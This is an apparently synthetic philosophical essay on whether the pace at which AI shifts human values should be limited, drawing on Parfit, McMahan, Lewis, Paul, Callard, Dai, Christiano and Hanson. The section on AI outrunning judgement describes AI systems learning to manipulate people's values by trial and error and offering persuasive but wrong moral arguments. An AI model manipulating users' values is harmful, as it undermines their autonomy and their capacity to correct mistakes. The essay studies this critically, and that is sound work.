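# Should the pace at which AI shifts human values be deliberately limited?

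## What limiting the pace of value change would mean

Values are the things people care about for their own sake and the standards they use in choosing. Individuals and societies both revise their values, usually slowly. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a society's values change over years, decades or even centuries. AI systems now advise people, keep them company and select much of what they read, all of which can change what they care about. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such change can be too fast even when nobody objects to the resulting values, and about whether designers should build AI systems to slow it down.

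A woman might put her family and home town ahead of her career at thirty, and reverse that order by seventy. In those forty years she might take a job in another city, bury her parents, fall out with a brother and reconcile with him, and change her mind about many things, sometimes changing it back. If she instead reached the same ranking in four months, while talking most evenings with an AI assistant about whether to take the job, and held it just as firmly, the change would be 120 times as fast. Is anything wrong with the faster change that is not also wrong with the slower one?

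Suppose one person's values change over forty years of ordinary life, and another's change just as much over four months of conversations with an AI assistant. Someone who objects only to the second case may be objecting to what filled the time rather than to the speed. Isolating speed would require comparing the same conversations with the same assistant, in the same order, spread over forty years in one case and four months in the other. Anyone who still objects to the faster change is objecting to its pace. The match can never be perfect, though, because nobody can learn in four months how a choice made at thirty looks at sixty. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is a difference in speed or in experience.

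### Values, beliefs and preferences

Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist who devised one of the most established questionnaires for measuring values, describes values as desirable goals that are tied to feeling, serve as standards and apply across situations, whereas norms and attitudes usually concern specific actions or objects (Schwartz, 2022). *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) adds that the relative importance of a person's values guides their choices. The woman in the example could therefore have changed her values without ceasing to love her family.

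A preference is a leaning towards one option over another, and it may be brief. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for four layers that coexist in a person: short-term wants, practical goals, the long-run commitments that make up an identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict, so a limit on change has to specify which of them it protects. Hardly anyone would want to slow changes in short-term wants, such as what to eat for dinner.

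A belief is what a person takes to be true, and a new belief can change how someone acts without changing their values. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, recalls a time when offering guests a cigarette was good manners. A host who did so today would shock them, because people now know that smoking is harmful. Yet the host may care about the guests as much as before. Kanwal and Tran's model of how AI influences people treats beliefs and preferences as separate variables, though a system can only infer either one from what a person says and does. The boundary is not perfectly sharp (Schwartz classes values as a special kind of belief, inseparable from feeling), but without it, any science lesson that changed a student's beliefs would count as value change.

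### Distance, direction, method and pace

Distance is how far the new values are from the old. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, revives a list that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew up in the 1960s. On this list, besides being gained or dropped, values can spread to different people within a society, rise or fall relative to one another, extend to new things, or acquire a new standard for what counts as living up to them. Most of the distance probably comes from values rising or falling relative to one another, since Swierstra observes that people differ little over which values are important but a great deal over which to put first when they have to choose.

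The direction of a change in values is whether the new values are better or worse than the old ones by some standard. The method is how the change came about, such as by argument, experience, repetition or deception, and it affects whether the person can accept the change as their own doing. The pace is how far the values move in a given time.

The pace of value change depends on the period over which it is measured. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults write advice on real dilemmas. Some of them first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything, while a control group read a fixed AI-written text. The conversations shifted people's reported priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points relative to the control group. By the next task, done without AI, the difference had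 almost disappeared. The pace of change was therefore startling over ten minutes but close to zero over the whole session. The researchers think the chats moved the priorities active at that moment, while a person's underlying hierarchy of values changes over years. A limit on pace would have to apply to this hierarchy, because otherwise it would forbid any conversation that briefly changes how someone sees a problem.

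Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, proposes seven criteria for how disruptive a technology is, and lists pace separately from the depth of its effects, their reversibility and the strength of feeling they provoke. Hopster considers a faster change more disruptive, other things equal, but a disruption can be welcome. A large change also need not be quick, though Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, report that theorists of moral revolutions disagree about this, with Kwame Anthony Appiah stressing the short timescale of radical moral change and Nigel Pleasants its cumulative character.

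A limit on pace alone would be neutral about which values people adopt, because pace is independent of direction. Much of its appeal lies in this neutrality, since people who cannot agree on which values are better might still agree on a speed. But a consistent supporter must also be willing to slow down changes that she regards as improvements.

### Whether pace matters in itself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2003) describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". If pace mattered in this way, a fast change of values would be worse than a slow one that was otherwise identical, even in its consequences. This is a demanding claim, because a religious conversion or the birth of a child can reorder someone's values within days, and anyone who thinks pace matters in itself has to find the speed of even these changes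 at least a little regrettable.

Pace could also matter because of its effects. Nickel argues that when one set of values suddenly and noticeably replaces another, people often become unsure which norms apply, and may then make wrong decisions or blame and trust the wrong people. If this is why speed matters, a quick change that confuses nobody is harmless. Nickel's own cases suggest that such changes exist. Teenagers who adopted the early internet's ethos, which stressed open access, were not giving up older values and felt no disruption. In network polarisation, by contrast, people drift gradually towards more extreme values inside like-minded groups, and this does damage partly because they do not notice it at first.

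Or pace could matter as a sign of some other problem. A bank doesn't object to fast spending as such, but it looks into a sudden burst because the card may have been stolen. Likewise, if someone's deepest commitments change completely in four months, one might suspect manipulation or illness.

These views support different policies. Someone who sees speed as a sign that something is wrong has reason to investigate fast changes and allow those where nothing is. Someone who objects to speed in itself has reason to cap them all. Someone worried about consequences could support either policy, since a cap may be the best available rule even if many of the changes it slows would have been harmless. Road speed limits apply to careful drivers for the same reason.

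### How AI can shift values

The most obvious way AI can shift values is direct persuasion, where a system argues for a view and its users move towards it. Experiments have mostly measured this effect on opinions about particular issues rather than on values.

Wording and defaults can influence people without any argument. Kanwal and Tran distinguish what an AI system does from its "interaction structure", which is how it presents information, frames options and asks for input. People favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than its mortality rate, though the two figures carry the same information. The conversations that Rahman and colleagues studied are another example, because the models advocated nothing but still selected which considerations to raise and how much to say about each.

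Small effects add up when people rely on an assistant habitually. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that assistants can influence their users' values through repeated use, while each exchange also updates the assistant's model of the user. Kanwal and Tran review older psychology that offers a plausible mechanism. After making a choice, people tend to value the chosen option more, especially when they had no firm preference to begin with. So someone who accepts an assistant's suggestions on many small matters may come to care about what it suggested.

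Technology can also change values without any conversation, by changing people's circumstances. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (Hopster and Rueda, 2025) builds on John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra's taxonomy of six mechanisms by which technology changes morality. Two of them concern decisions. Technology adds options, as when mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a body going after the brain had stopped, which raised the question of whether to do so for the organs. It also changes the drawbacks of an option. Reliable contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from above 85 per cent to below 5 per cent, by some estimates, and the taboo on sex before marriage weakened.

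Three more mechanisms concern relationships. Technology makes new ones possible, including those with robots and AI systems, which leave people to work out what, if anything, they owe to a machine. It changes what people expect of each other, so that a worker with a smartphone now seems rude for not answering an email at night. It also shifts power, as when car salespeople began to deal more honestly with buyers who could compare prices online. The last mechanism changes how people perceive things. For example, obstetric ultrasound let parents see the foetus as a separate being and a possible patient.

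According to Swierstra, morality consists mostly of routines so self-evident that people follow them without thinking. A new technology unsettles a routine, for example by letting people break a rule without the usual consequences, or by turning what used to be fate into a choice. People then have to argue about what they had taken for granted, and sometimes they settle into a new routine. This happened with organ transplantation. Surgeons could not decently take vital organs from the living, and organs from the completely dead were of no use. The new definition of "brain death" took a few years to resolve this conflict; Hopster and Rueda cite that concept as an example of how moral concepts shape a technology's moral effects. Then better drugs made transplants routine, patients began to claim them as a right, donor organs ran short, and the Dutch have been arguing since the 1970s about how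 to end the shortage.

A technology may arrive on a particular date while values change unevenly over the following decades. Swierstra writes that more than forty years after the contraceptive pill reached the Netherlands, it had still changed nothing for many Dutch people. Swierstra sees the unsettling of values as an invitation to learn rather than as decay, although it makes life harder and trust more difficult. The remedy Swierstra proposes is greater moral resilience, not slower technology.

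### What a limit could apply to

The narrowest target is one system's effect on one user. A rate limit here would cap how fast the system may move a person's values away from their baseline, meaning how those values would have developed without the system. The case of the woman and her assistant raises a question about this kind of effect.

Limits on how far a company's AI shifts each user's values and limits on how far it shifts the average can each miss changes that the other would catch. Suppose an assistant moves each of 100 million people by a twentieth of a point a year on some scale of values, always towards personal achievement. Nobody would notice, and a cap of a tenth of a point a year per person would allow it, yet in ten years the average user would have moved by half a point. Now suppose it moves every user by half a point in a year, half of them up and half down. That would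 break the cap for every user but leave the average unchanged. The case where everyone moves the same way is plausible. Rahman and colleagues found that all three companies' models pushed people in closely similar directions, though only briefly and without making their values detectably more alike.

The widest level is the speed at which AI changes society. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still work for an employer who uses one and send their children to a school where other pupils do. Capping conversations would not prevent this influence. Slowing it would require companies to release AI systems more slowly and institutions to adopt them more slowly. AI's contribution to a change is also hardest to measure at this level. Hopster and colleagues insist that technology is never the only cause of a moral change, and Nickel adds that the same technology can push different groups in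 different directions, which a society-wide average would hide.

### Five positions

Three positions favour slower change, and two oppose a limit.

1. Rapid change harms the person who changes, because it breaks links between who they were and who they become.
2. Values should change no faster than people can test them, by living with them and seeing what follows.
3. Rapid change damages relations between generations, because people who share a society, and often a home, stop having enough in common.
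4. The method of influence matters and its speed does not, so an honest argument may change someone overnight, while manipulation is wrong however slowly it works.
5. Slowing value change does harm, because it holds people to values they would be better off leaving behind.

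## The view that rapid change harms the person who changes

On this view, the woman who reorders her values in four months loses links to the person she used to be. She would have kept those links, or at least lost them later, if she had taken forty years to arrive at the same values. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of these links. He was writing about personal identity rather than the pace of change, but his account includes something close to a limit on how fast a person can change and still be the same person.

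### Connectedness and continuity

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes direct psychological connections between a person at one time and the same person at another. For example, she remembers an experience she had yesterday, carries out an intention she formed last week, or still has a belief, desire or character trait that she had a year ago. Psychological connectedness consists of such direct connections, and it comes in degrees because there may be several thousand of them or only one. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of seventy may have few direct connections to herself at thirty, but she has many to herself at sixty-nine, who had many to herself at sixty-eight, and so on back to thirty.

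Continuity can therefore survive the replacement of every original part. In Parfit's physical analogy, workers repair a wooden ship in harbour for fifty years until none of the original wood is left, yet it is still the same ship. A mind's convictions might likewise change one at a time until none of the original ones remain. If only continuity mattered, this would be no loss, and faster change would be no worse as long as it preserved continuity.

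Parfit doubts that anyone can say precisely how strong each link in the chain must be, but he suggests that a person has enough connections if, over any day, she has at least half as many as hold over every day in the lives of nearly everyone. This is a very loose limit on the rate of psychological change. Someone who kept only half her connections from each day to the next would have about 1 per cent of the original ones after a week, and would still count as the same person. If the woman in the example replaced half her values in four months, she would lose only about 0.6 per cent of them a day. Values are also only some of the connections that Parfit counts, so a person could probably wake up one morning with entirely new values and stay within the limit, as long as she kept most of her memories, factual beliefs and habits.

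The threshold, however, settles only whether someone is still the same person, and Parfit thinks that losing connectedness matters even well above it. Suppose you knew that in two days you would remember nothing from before tomorrow. The chain of memory would be unbroken, yet most people would deeply regret the loss. A person could also stop loving everyone she now loves without any break in continuity. Nor does Parfit want his desires and concerns to keep fluctuating, although such a life could be fully continuous. The claim that rapid change does harm rests on these regrets rather than on the threshold.

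Parfit points out exceptions to the view that rapid change harms the person who changes. Hypnosis might rid someone of untidiness, laziness, a fear of flying, a nicotine addiction and all memory of a wretched past. She would lose much psychological connectedness, but the loss would be welcome. Parfit suggests that how good or bad a change is for a person depends both on how much connectedness remains and on what she thinks of the features she ends up with. On this view, a limit on pace loses some of the neutrality that made it attractive, because its designer could not simply count the values a user was losing, but would have to know which of them the user was glad to lose.

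This argument assumes that the connections are worth caring about. On Parfit's account, a person's existence consists of a brain, a body and a series of linked events, with no soul or other further fact behind them. Some philosophers reply that, if this is right, nobody has any reason to be specially concerned about her own future. Parfit calls this the Extreme Claim. He admits that he has found no argument that refutes either it or the moderate alternative, on which the connections do supply a reason. Someone who accepts the Extreme Claim has no special reason to worry about losing her own connections to the future, however quickly that happens.

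### Identity and the case of Methuselah

A person facing a drastic change might object that whoever comes out of it won't be her. Parfit thinks this is the wrong worry, because identity is not what matters. Jeff McMahan's *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests* describes Parfit's main argument, which imagines a surgeon transplanting the two halves of a dying man's brain into the bodies of his two identical brothers, whose own brains have been destroyed. Had only one half survived, the man would have survived with it. But he cannot be two people, so Parfit concludes that he ceases to exist, yet keeps most of what mattered to him in surviving. If Parfit is right, the harm of a rapid change must lie in weaker psychological connections between the person before and after it, rather than in her ceasing to be herself. The harm therefore comes in degrees, and other things can outweigh it.

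David Lewis, an American philosopher, agreed with Parfit that the connections matter but wanted to keep the common-sense belief that identity matters too. "Survival and Identity" (1976) treats a person as made up of short-lived stages, each related to all the others. *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983) compares persons with trains. The comparison is only partial, because a train can be any length as long as each car is coupled to the next, whereas a person in Lewis's sense can last only as long as direct connections do.

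Lewis imagined that Methuselah, the biblical patriarch who lived for 969 years, gradually acquired new memories, opinions and ambitions until he had almost nothing in common with his earlier self. Lewis chose such a long life because most people die before they change that much. He concluded that Methuselah's one body houses many overlapping persons. Each of them lasts 137 years if that is the cut-off, but the choice of cut-off is arbitrary.

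Methuselah's problem comes from the length of his life, but faster change would have the same effect. If an ordinary woman changed ten times as fast as he does, she would go through 137 years' worth of his change in under fourteen years, and a life of eighty years would contain several of Lewis's persons, one after another. This is about the most dramatic form the harm could take.

Few people will want to go that far. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) argues that it is implausible for a body to hold a different person merely because it has outlived its early connections. Parfit makes almost the opposite objection in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), his reply to Lewis. He points out that nobody needs to live as long as Methuselah for weakening connections to matter, because they weaken over every actual life. Some people already care less about their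 old age because fewer of their present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it, and Parfit does not think them irrational.

### What a person has at stake in her future

McMahan turns this thought into a theory of interests. The strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely she is linked to the future self who will receive it. These links normally weaken over time, so she normally has a stronger interest in a benefit next year than in the same benefit in thirty years. When she changes rapidly, the links weaken sooner.

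The links never reach zero while the same brain stays conscious. McMahan imagines a process that erases all of someone's memories, beliefs and desires without interrupting consciousness, and is immediately followed by torture. McMahan thinks it would be rational for the person to fear the torture. So even the complete replacement of a person's values would not turn her future into a stranger's. McMahan thinks bare consciousness counts for much less when it comes to benefits, or to anything in the distant future.

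Evidence suggests that people reason in roughly this way about themselves. *Psychological connectedness and intertemporal choice* reports two studies in which participants rated how connected they felt to later parts of their lives. The more connected they felt to a later time, the less they discounted money or good days at work that would come then. In three further studies, participants read about characters who went through a life-changing event at different ages. Those studies varied when the change came, not how quickly it happened.

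It is less clear that a weakened interest is itself a harm. McMahan uses the theory to explain why death is no great misfortune for a fetus, which has hardly any links to its later self and therefore little at stake. By the same reasoning, a woman who is about to change quickly has less to lose from whatever happens to her afterwards. To call the change harmful, one has to add that it makes her future worth less to her as she is now. That seems a fair addition. But according to *The Ethics of Killing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, McMahan does not think the wrongness of killing a person depends on the strength of these interests, because they differ so much between young and old. He bases it on respect for persons instead. One could say the same about changing a person's values, in which case the number of links broken would not be the main thing wrong with it.

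### The same change at two speeds

An invented example shows how much difference speed can make. One person keeps 98 per cent of her value connections each year for 30 years, which leaves her with about 55 per cent of her original values (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Another keeps only 80 per cent a year, reaches 55 per cent after about 2.7 years, and then stops changing. Both end up equally far from where they began, but after five years the slow changer still has 90 per cent of her original values, while the quick one has 55 per cent.

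McMahan gives no formula, but suppose a benefit's importance to the first self is its size multiplied by the remaining connectedness. A benefit of 10 units then counts for 9.0 in the slow case and 5.5 in the quick one if it comes after five years, and for 5.5 in both if it comes after thirty. Total connectedness to the first self over the thirty years is about 22.5 for the slow changer and 16.9 for the quick one, out of a possible 30. So the pace of change matters even though the endpoint is the same.

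But the quick changer in this example also changes early, so the table below moves her 2.7 years of rapid change to the middle and then to the end of the period. It also adds a second measure, the average connectedness between any two moments in the 30 years, which gives the first self no special standing.

| When the change happens | Connectedness to the first self, summed over 30 years | Average connectedness between any two moments |
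|---|---|---|
| Gradually, over all 30 years | 22.5 | 0.83 |
| In the first 2.7 years | 16.9 | 0.96 |
| In the middle 2.7 years | 23.1 | 0.77 |
| In the last 2.7 years | 29.3 | 0.96 |

A quick change in the middle of the period gives a slightly higher sum than the gradual change, and a quick change at the end gives a much higher sum. Someone who cares only about the first self should therefore want the change to come late, or preferably never, but has no particular reason to want it slow.

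The second measure also counts against the view. It ranks the early, quick change well above the gradual one, because the person spends nearly all of the 30 years with settled values. A quick change is worse than a gradual one only when it falls near the middle and splits the period into two long parts that have less in common. One might reply that the first self deserves special standing because she is the one who exists when the assistant starts talking to her. This reply is reasonable and fits McMahan's focus on present interests, but it supports keeping her as she is for as long as possible.

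Connectedness gives a better objection to rapid change that never stops. Someone who kept 80 per cent of her values every year for 30 years would end with about 0.1 per cent of her original values, and the average connectedness between two moments of her life would be only 0.25. Parfit did not want such an episodic life. But she has also moved much further than the others, and an influence budget, which caps the total shift, could protect her just as well as a rate limit could.

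### What people think makes someone a different person

The calculation treats all values as equally important links, but people regard some parts of the mind as far more central to the self than others. In the first of five experiments in *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), 148 Americans each read one of five versions of a story about Jim, an accountant who needs a partial brain transplant after a car crash. They then rated how much they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when Jim thought and acted as before, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 both when he lost his memories and when he lost all his desires. It passed the neutral midpoint of 4 only when he lost his moral conscience, reaching 4.8.

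The second experiment asked 209 people how much someone would change after taking a pill that permanently removed one trait, from 0 per cent (the same person) to 100 per cent (a completely different person). Ratings averaged 60.7 for moral traits, 51.8 for personality, 40.4 for desires and preferences, 39.2 for memories and 37.7 for perception. In the fifth experiment, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, at the age of 25, and rated how much each of 56 changes would alter the friend's true self. Moral changes again had the highest average, at 62.3, compared with 45.3 for personality and 31.1 for preferences. The finding seems solid, since FORRT's *The essential moral self* lists a successful 2025 replication by Feldman and Wong, which also compared morality with ideology and religion.

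The pill and the forty-year absence allow a rough comparison of speeds. Moral change scored 60.7 when it came from a pill and 62.3 when it had forty years to happen, so the scores don't suggest that people found the sudden version more disruptive. But the two experiments used different people, traits and questions, and the friend's changes might have happened at any point in the forty years. A proper test, which none of these experiments ran, would describe the same change to two groups and tell one that it took four months and the other that it took forty years.

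Moral traits are also not quite the same as values. A woman who comes to put her career ahead of her home town has not become cruel or dishonest. Her change may be closer to a change in what participants treated as desires, such as wanting to be a doctor, which scored 35.5 in the pill experiment. The results suggest that connections to a person's moral character should count for more than connections to the other things she cares about, and perhaps that a change like hers weakens her connection to her earlier self less than it seems to.

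People also say that changes for the better make someone "a different person". The two pills with the highest scores removed psychopathy (73.6) and paedophilia (70.4), and hardly anyone would call either a loss. *Investigating the Moral Self* cites work by Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols in which moral improvement and moral decline both disrupted identity more than memory loss did. Decline may have the larger effect. Kevin Tobia's "Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect" (2015) adapted the story of a nineteenth-century railway foreman whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. In one version a kind man became cruel, and in the other a cruel man became kind. Participants were more inclined to say that he was no longer the same person when he became cruel, although the two changes were the same size. So when people say that a rapid change of values has made someone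 a stranger, they may partly be reporting that they dislike the new values.

### Changes that people welcome afterwards

According to the Acts of the Apostles, Saul of Tarsus was on his way to arrest Christians in Damascus when a vision stopped him, and within days he was preaching their faith. Few changes of values are faster, or more firmly endorsed by the person who changed. If speed harms the person who changes, then Saul was harmed, and he would have been better off, at least in this respect, if he had converted over twenty years.

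A defender of the view can answer that Saul's later gratitude proves little, since he judged the change by the values it had given him. McMahan describes a related difficulty: someone injured early in life may rationally prefer the life she has, with the particular people and projects she has come to love, to the better life she would have had without the injury. McMahan thinks the difficulty is less serious for adults, because they already have strong interests that the harm frustrates. By that reasoning, Saul's interest in stamping out Christianity counts against his conversion. But a slow conversion would also have frustrated that interest, only later, so the objection is again to the change and its date rather than to its speed.

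Parfit's remarks on imprudence give the defender little support, because they concern a later self who has good reason to complain. Parfit describes a boy who starts to smoke, hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later, and who so treats his future self much as he would treat a stranger. Parfit argues that if it would be wrong to impose such a risk on someone else, it is also wrong to impose it on one's own later self, and that this strengthens the case for intervening. After a welcome conversion, the later self has no complaint, and the earlier self, who might have had one, went along with the change.

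L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), explains why the earlier self cannot easily judge the change. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they most care about. Paul's main example is having a child. A woman cannot know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her or what she will then want, so she cannot choose by comparing how much she would value each outcome. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to find out who she would become. This weakens the case for rejecting a quick change because it conflicts with her present values. It does not favour a slow change either, since a woman of thirty knows just as little about what she will care about at seventy.

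Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that people facing such choices give some weight to their past and future values as well as their present ones. The right choice can depend on the weights. Suppose a woman will come to care more about her career whatever she does. By her present values, staying in her home town scores 8 and leaving scores 4. By her later values, staying scores 3 and leaving scores 9. If both selves count equally, leaving averages 6.5 and staying 5.5. If the later self counts only 0.55 as much, in line with the connectedness in the earlier example, staying has the higher weighted average, 6.2 to 5.8.

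The pace of change affects how many years a person holds each set of values. If her values in each year count equally, a quick early change gives the new values more weight because she holds them for longer. That can alter which choice is best for her, but it does not make the quick change itself harmful.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people acquire most of their important values by working towards them rather than in a single decision. A student may take a music class because she wants to love music that so far bores her. She has only a dim idea of what there is to love in it, but that is enough to guide her, and her understanding improves as she learns. When she comes to love the music, she has carried out an intention she formed earlier. In Parfit's terms this is a direct connection between her earlier and later selves, and a count of the values she kept would miss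 it. Someone who aspires to change can therefore change a great deal and lose less than the calculation implies. Saul did not intend to change, so he had no such connection.

Aspiration usually takes years, but Callard's account sets no minimum time. If an AI tutor helped the student come to love the music in four months instead of four years, her link to her earlier self would be just as strong, provided that she had wanted to love it and had done the listening herself.

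## The view that values should not change faster than they can be tested

The music student chose her new love, but she may still regret it. If she gives up a chemistry degree for the piano, she might need several years to discover that she plays no better than thousands of others and misses the laboratory. The worry is that she is making a mistake, and that the faster her values change, the further she will have gone before she finds out. Someone can share this worry without minding that she becomes a different person.

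The argument has three premises. People sometimes adopt values they would reject if they knew what living by them was like. They usually find this out only after a delay, because the consequences take time to appear. Their values keep changing during the delay, so faster change takes them further in the wrong direction.

### How far a mistake can go

Suppose a 100-point scale measures how much weight the woman in the earlier example gives to her career relative to her family. Her values are shifting towards her career, and at some point they pass the balance that would suit her best. She notices three years later, when her marriage has cooled and old friends have stopped ringing. If her values shift by 2 points a year, she will have overshot by 6 points by then, compared with 60 points if they shift by 20 points a year.

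The overshoot is the pace multiplied by the delay, so whether a pace is too fast depends on how quickly people correct their mistakes. If blunt friends or better habits of reflection cut her delay from three years to about sixteen weeks (0.3 years), she could move by 20 points a year and still overshoot by only 6 points. A rate limit based on this argument would therefore rise as people got better at spotting mistakes and fall if they got worse.

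In *Our Big Oops*, the American economist Robin Hanson compares a culture to a car. Whether the car stays on the road depends on its speed, how sharply the road bends, and how long the driver takes to see a bend and turn the wheel. The comparison suggests an extra reason for caution about AI, which could speed up the change in people's values and also bend the road, by altering the circumstances those values have to suit.

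A delay does more harm when change accelerates. In *The Moral Problem of Accelerating Change*, Danaher (2017) recalls the puzzle of a lily pad that doubles in size every day and covers a pond on day 48. A gardener who always noticed its growth a day late would miss almost nothing in the first month, but on the last day would miss growth covering half the pond.

The calculation measures the delay in years, which suits some mistakes better than others. A woman who is coming to care only about winning may lose her friends as soon as she reaches a certain point on the scale, whether that takes a month or ten years. The speed of the change then doesn't affect how far she overshoots. Speed matters when the consequences take years to appear, as when children grow up hardly knowing a parent.

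The calculation also assumes that she can still recognise the mistake. After moving 6 points she still cares about her marriage nearly as much as she did, but after moving 60 she will judge its cooling by her new values and may not see it as a loss. Fast change therefore looks more dangerous, because it can disable the judgement that would have corrected it. But it also becomes harder to say what counts as a mistake, since she may simply have changed her mind. Her new values are most naturally called mistaken if she would reject them after seeing the consequences and thinking about them calmly, though people may disagree about what counts as calm thought. A limit would delay good changes along with bad ones, so the argument is strongest where mistakes are hard to undo.

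### When AI outruns people's judgement

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophy of AI, described two ways in which AI could corrupt human values. The first could happen even with an aligned AI, meaning one that sincerely tries to do what its users want. Machine-learning systems do well on inputs that resemble their training data but often fail on unfamiliar ones, especially adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has found by searching for ways to fool the system. Dai expects human values to have the same weakness, and suspects that people judge sensibly only within a small range of the situations they could face.

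An aligned AI might do damage by helping. It could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such new situations, that their moral development could not keep up and applying their values would yield more or less random answers. It could offer pleasures that some part of them cannot resist, as video games and social media already do. It could stumble on options they wrongly judge to be good while trying to learn what they most want. If they asked for help with a moral question, it might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai accepts that new technology would cause some of this trouble without AI, but expects AI to speed up such technology more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle it.

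Anders Sandberg examined mismatched speeds more generally in *There Is Plenty of Time at the Bottom* (2019). He calls the way computers speed up processes "time compression" and warns that people can lose control of processes that run too fast for them to follow.

One reader objected to Dai that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason step by step and notice when a question is beyond them. Dai replied that such reasoning may well reach the right answer if people have enough time and friendly company to discuss it with, but that it often goes wrong in the short and even medium run. Gut feeling and reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. But sometimes both err in the same direction, and Dai suggests that Nazism and cults show how human persuaders have already overcome this safeguard. If Dai is right, a persuasive but wrong argument does harm before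 people find the flaw, so someone who rebuilt her life around it within a week would have done better to wait.

Dai's second problem is deliberate manipulation. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error, because it can easily check whether the target now accepts the intended values. Nobody has an equally clear test for defending people, because it is hard to tell manipulation from useful information. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, but they would lose the conversations that help them correct their mistakes. A slower pace would give defenders more time but would not make their task easier.

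### Separating deliberation from competition

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an American AI alignment researcher, proposed separating deliberation, in which people think about what they want, learn from one another and settle disagreements, from competition, in which they make money, run political campaigns and fight wars. The two now happen together, and competition pushes people towards whichever values win, whether or not they would choose them on reflection. Christiano expects AI to make competition faster and more complex over the next hundred years, and fears that this will derail deliberation.

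One remedy would be to pause competition until people have worked out what they want. But this would mean stopping much economic development as well as war, since either could leave one side stronger. Christiano prefers to separate competition from deliberation. Alice and Bob would each have an AI compete for them, making money and keeping them safe, while they deliberated at whatever speed suited them. Human values could then change at a human pace even as AI sped up economic change.

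Christiano would also take changes to human nature slowly. He sees no need to hurry, even if people could be made much cleverer, because the moral change that people know and trust comes from many of them thinking and talking, gradually adjusting their norms, and raising new generations. He thinks this process might go faster than it has in the past, but not so fast that people become disoriented.

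Persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either category. Alice can learn from Bob by talking to him, but Bob can use the same conversation to manipulate her. Christiano also finds the loss of competition a little frightening, because competition punishes people who fool themselves. A community that reasons badly normally loses ground to its neighbours, but it could stay wrong indefinitely if its AI kept it safe and rich.

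Dai pressed this point in the comments, suggesting that people may have reasoned as well as they have only because competition forced them to. The intellectual habits of the European Enlightenment spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, a society's standards of reasoning might drift as fashions in clothes do. Dai guessed that failures of deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed at a loss of about 10 per cent from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10 per cent from harder ones, and saw little evidence that societies go permanently wrong. He was more worried about value lock-in, where people commit to a poor view and can no longer revise it.

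Neither of them could point to a society that had deliberated in safety for centuries, so the numbers are guesses. But if Dai is even partly right, slowing down is not enough, because extra time corrects mistakes only if some process finds them.

### Cultural drift

Hanson believes that natural selection among cultures used to be this process but has largely stopped working. Three hundred years ago, he writes in *Our Big Oops*, there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, all reluctant to change. War, famine and disease tested them constantly, and when one drifted into harmful habits, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then a few hundred national cultures have crushed the peasant ones, and a single elite culture now dominates the world. Cultures hardly ever die now. Selection works mainly through some groups having more children than others, which takes centuries.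 Meanwhile the world economy doubles in under twenty years, and the public's greatest heroes are activists who push for new norms.

In *Fear Change*, Hanson explains that he does not have the same worry about technology, since people can usually try a new tool locally and judge the result. A farmer can test a plough on one field and go back to the old one after a bad harvest. But one family can hardly test new marriage norms by itself, because norms work only when a community shares them, so they can be judged only by what happens to the whole community. Hanson concludes that values have probably been changing for centuries faster than selection could vet them, and he thinks falling birth rates are the most plausible symptom so far.

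It is not obvious who should see this as bad. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish, who double in number every twenty years, replace dwindling liberal societies, selection is working as it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that would disappear with it, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent a Christian one from replacing it. That is a sensible reason for a liberal to worry. But selection tests only whether a culture lasts, and a cruel one might last very well. Cultures can also correct some mistakes without dying out, because people drop ideas that clash with their other beliefs, although Hanson thinks this is a weak test of values.

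The remedies he considers include dividing the world into small, insular groups and reviving poverty, war and disease, and he admits that they would do severe harm. It seems safer to conclude only that a fair trial of a new norm takes a community and perhaps a generation, and that several communities trying different norms will learn more than a single community would. If a few AI systems advised most of the world and leaned the same way, there would be fewer independent trials to compare, and slowing the systems down would not restore the missing trials.

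### Moral skill

People need practice to judge new values well. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), the philosopher Shannon Vallor observes that Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha could assume that their followers' children would face much the same moral questions as their parents. People today cannot foresee even the next few decades of technology, a condition Vallor calls "acute technosocial opacity". Danaher draws out the argument that people can give useful moral guidance only if they can predict the circumstances in which they will act. Accelerating technology makes those circumstances extremely hard to predict, and so makes guidance harder to give. The invention of vaccines, for example, gave parents something close to a duty to vaccinate their children.

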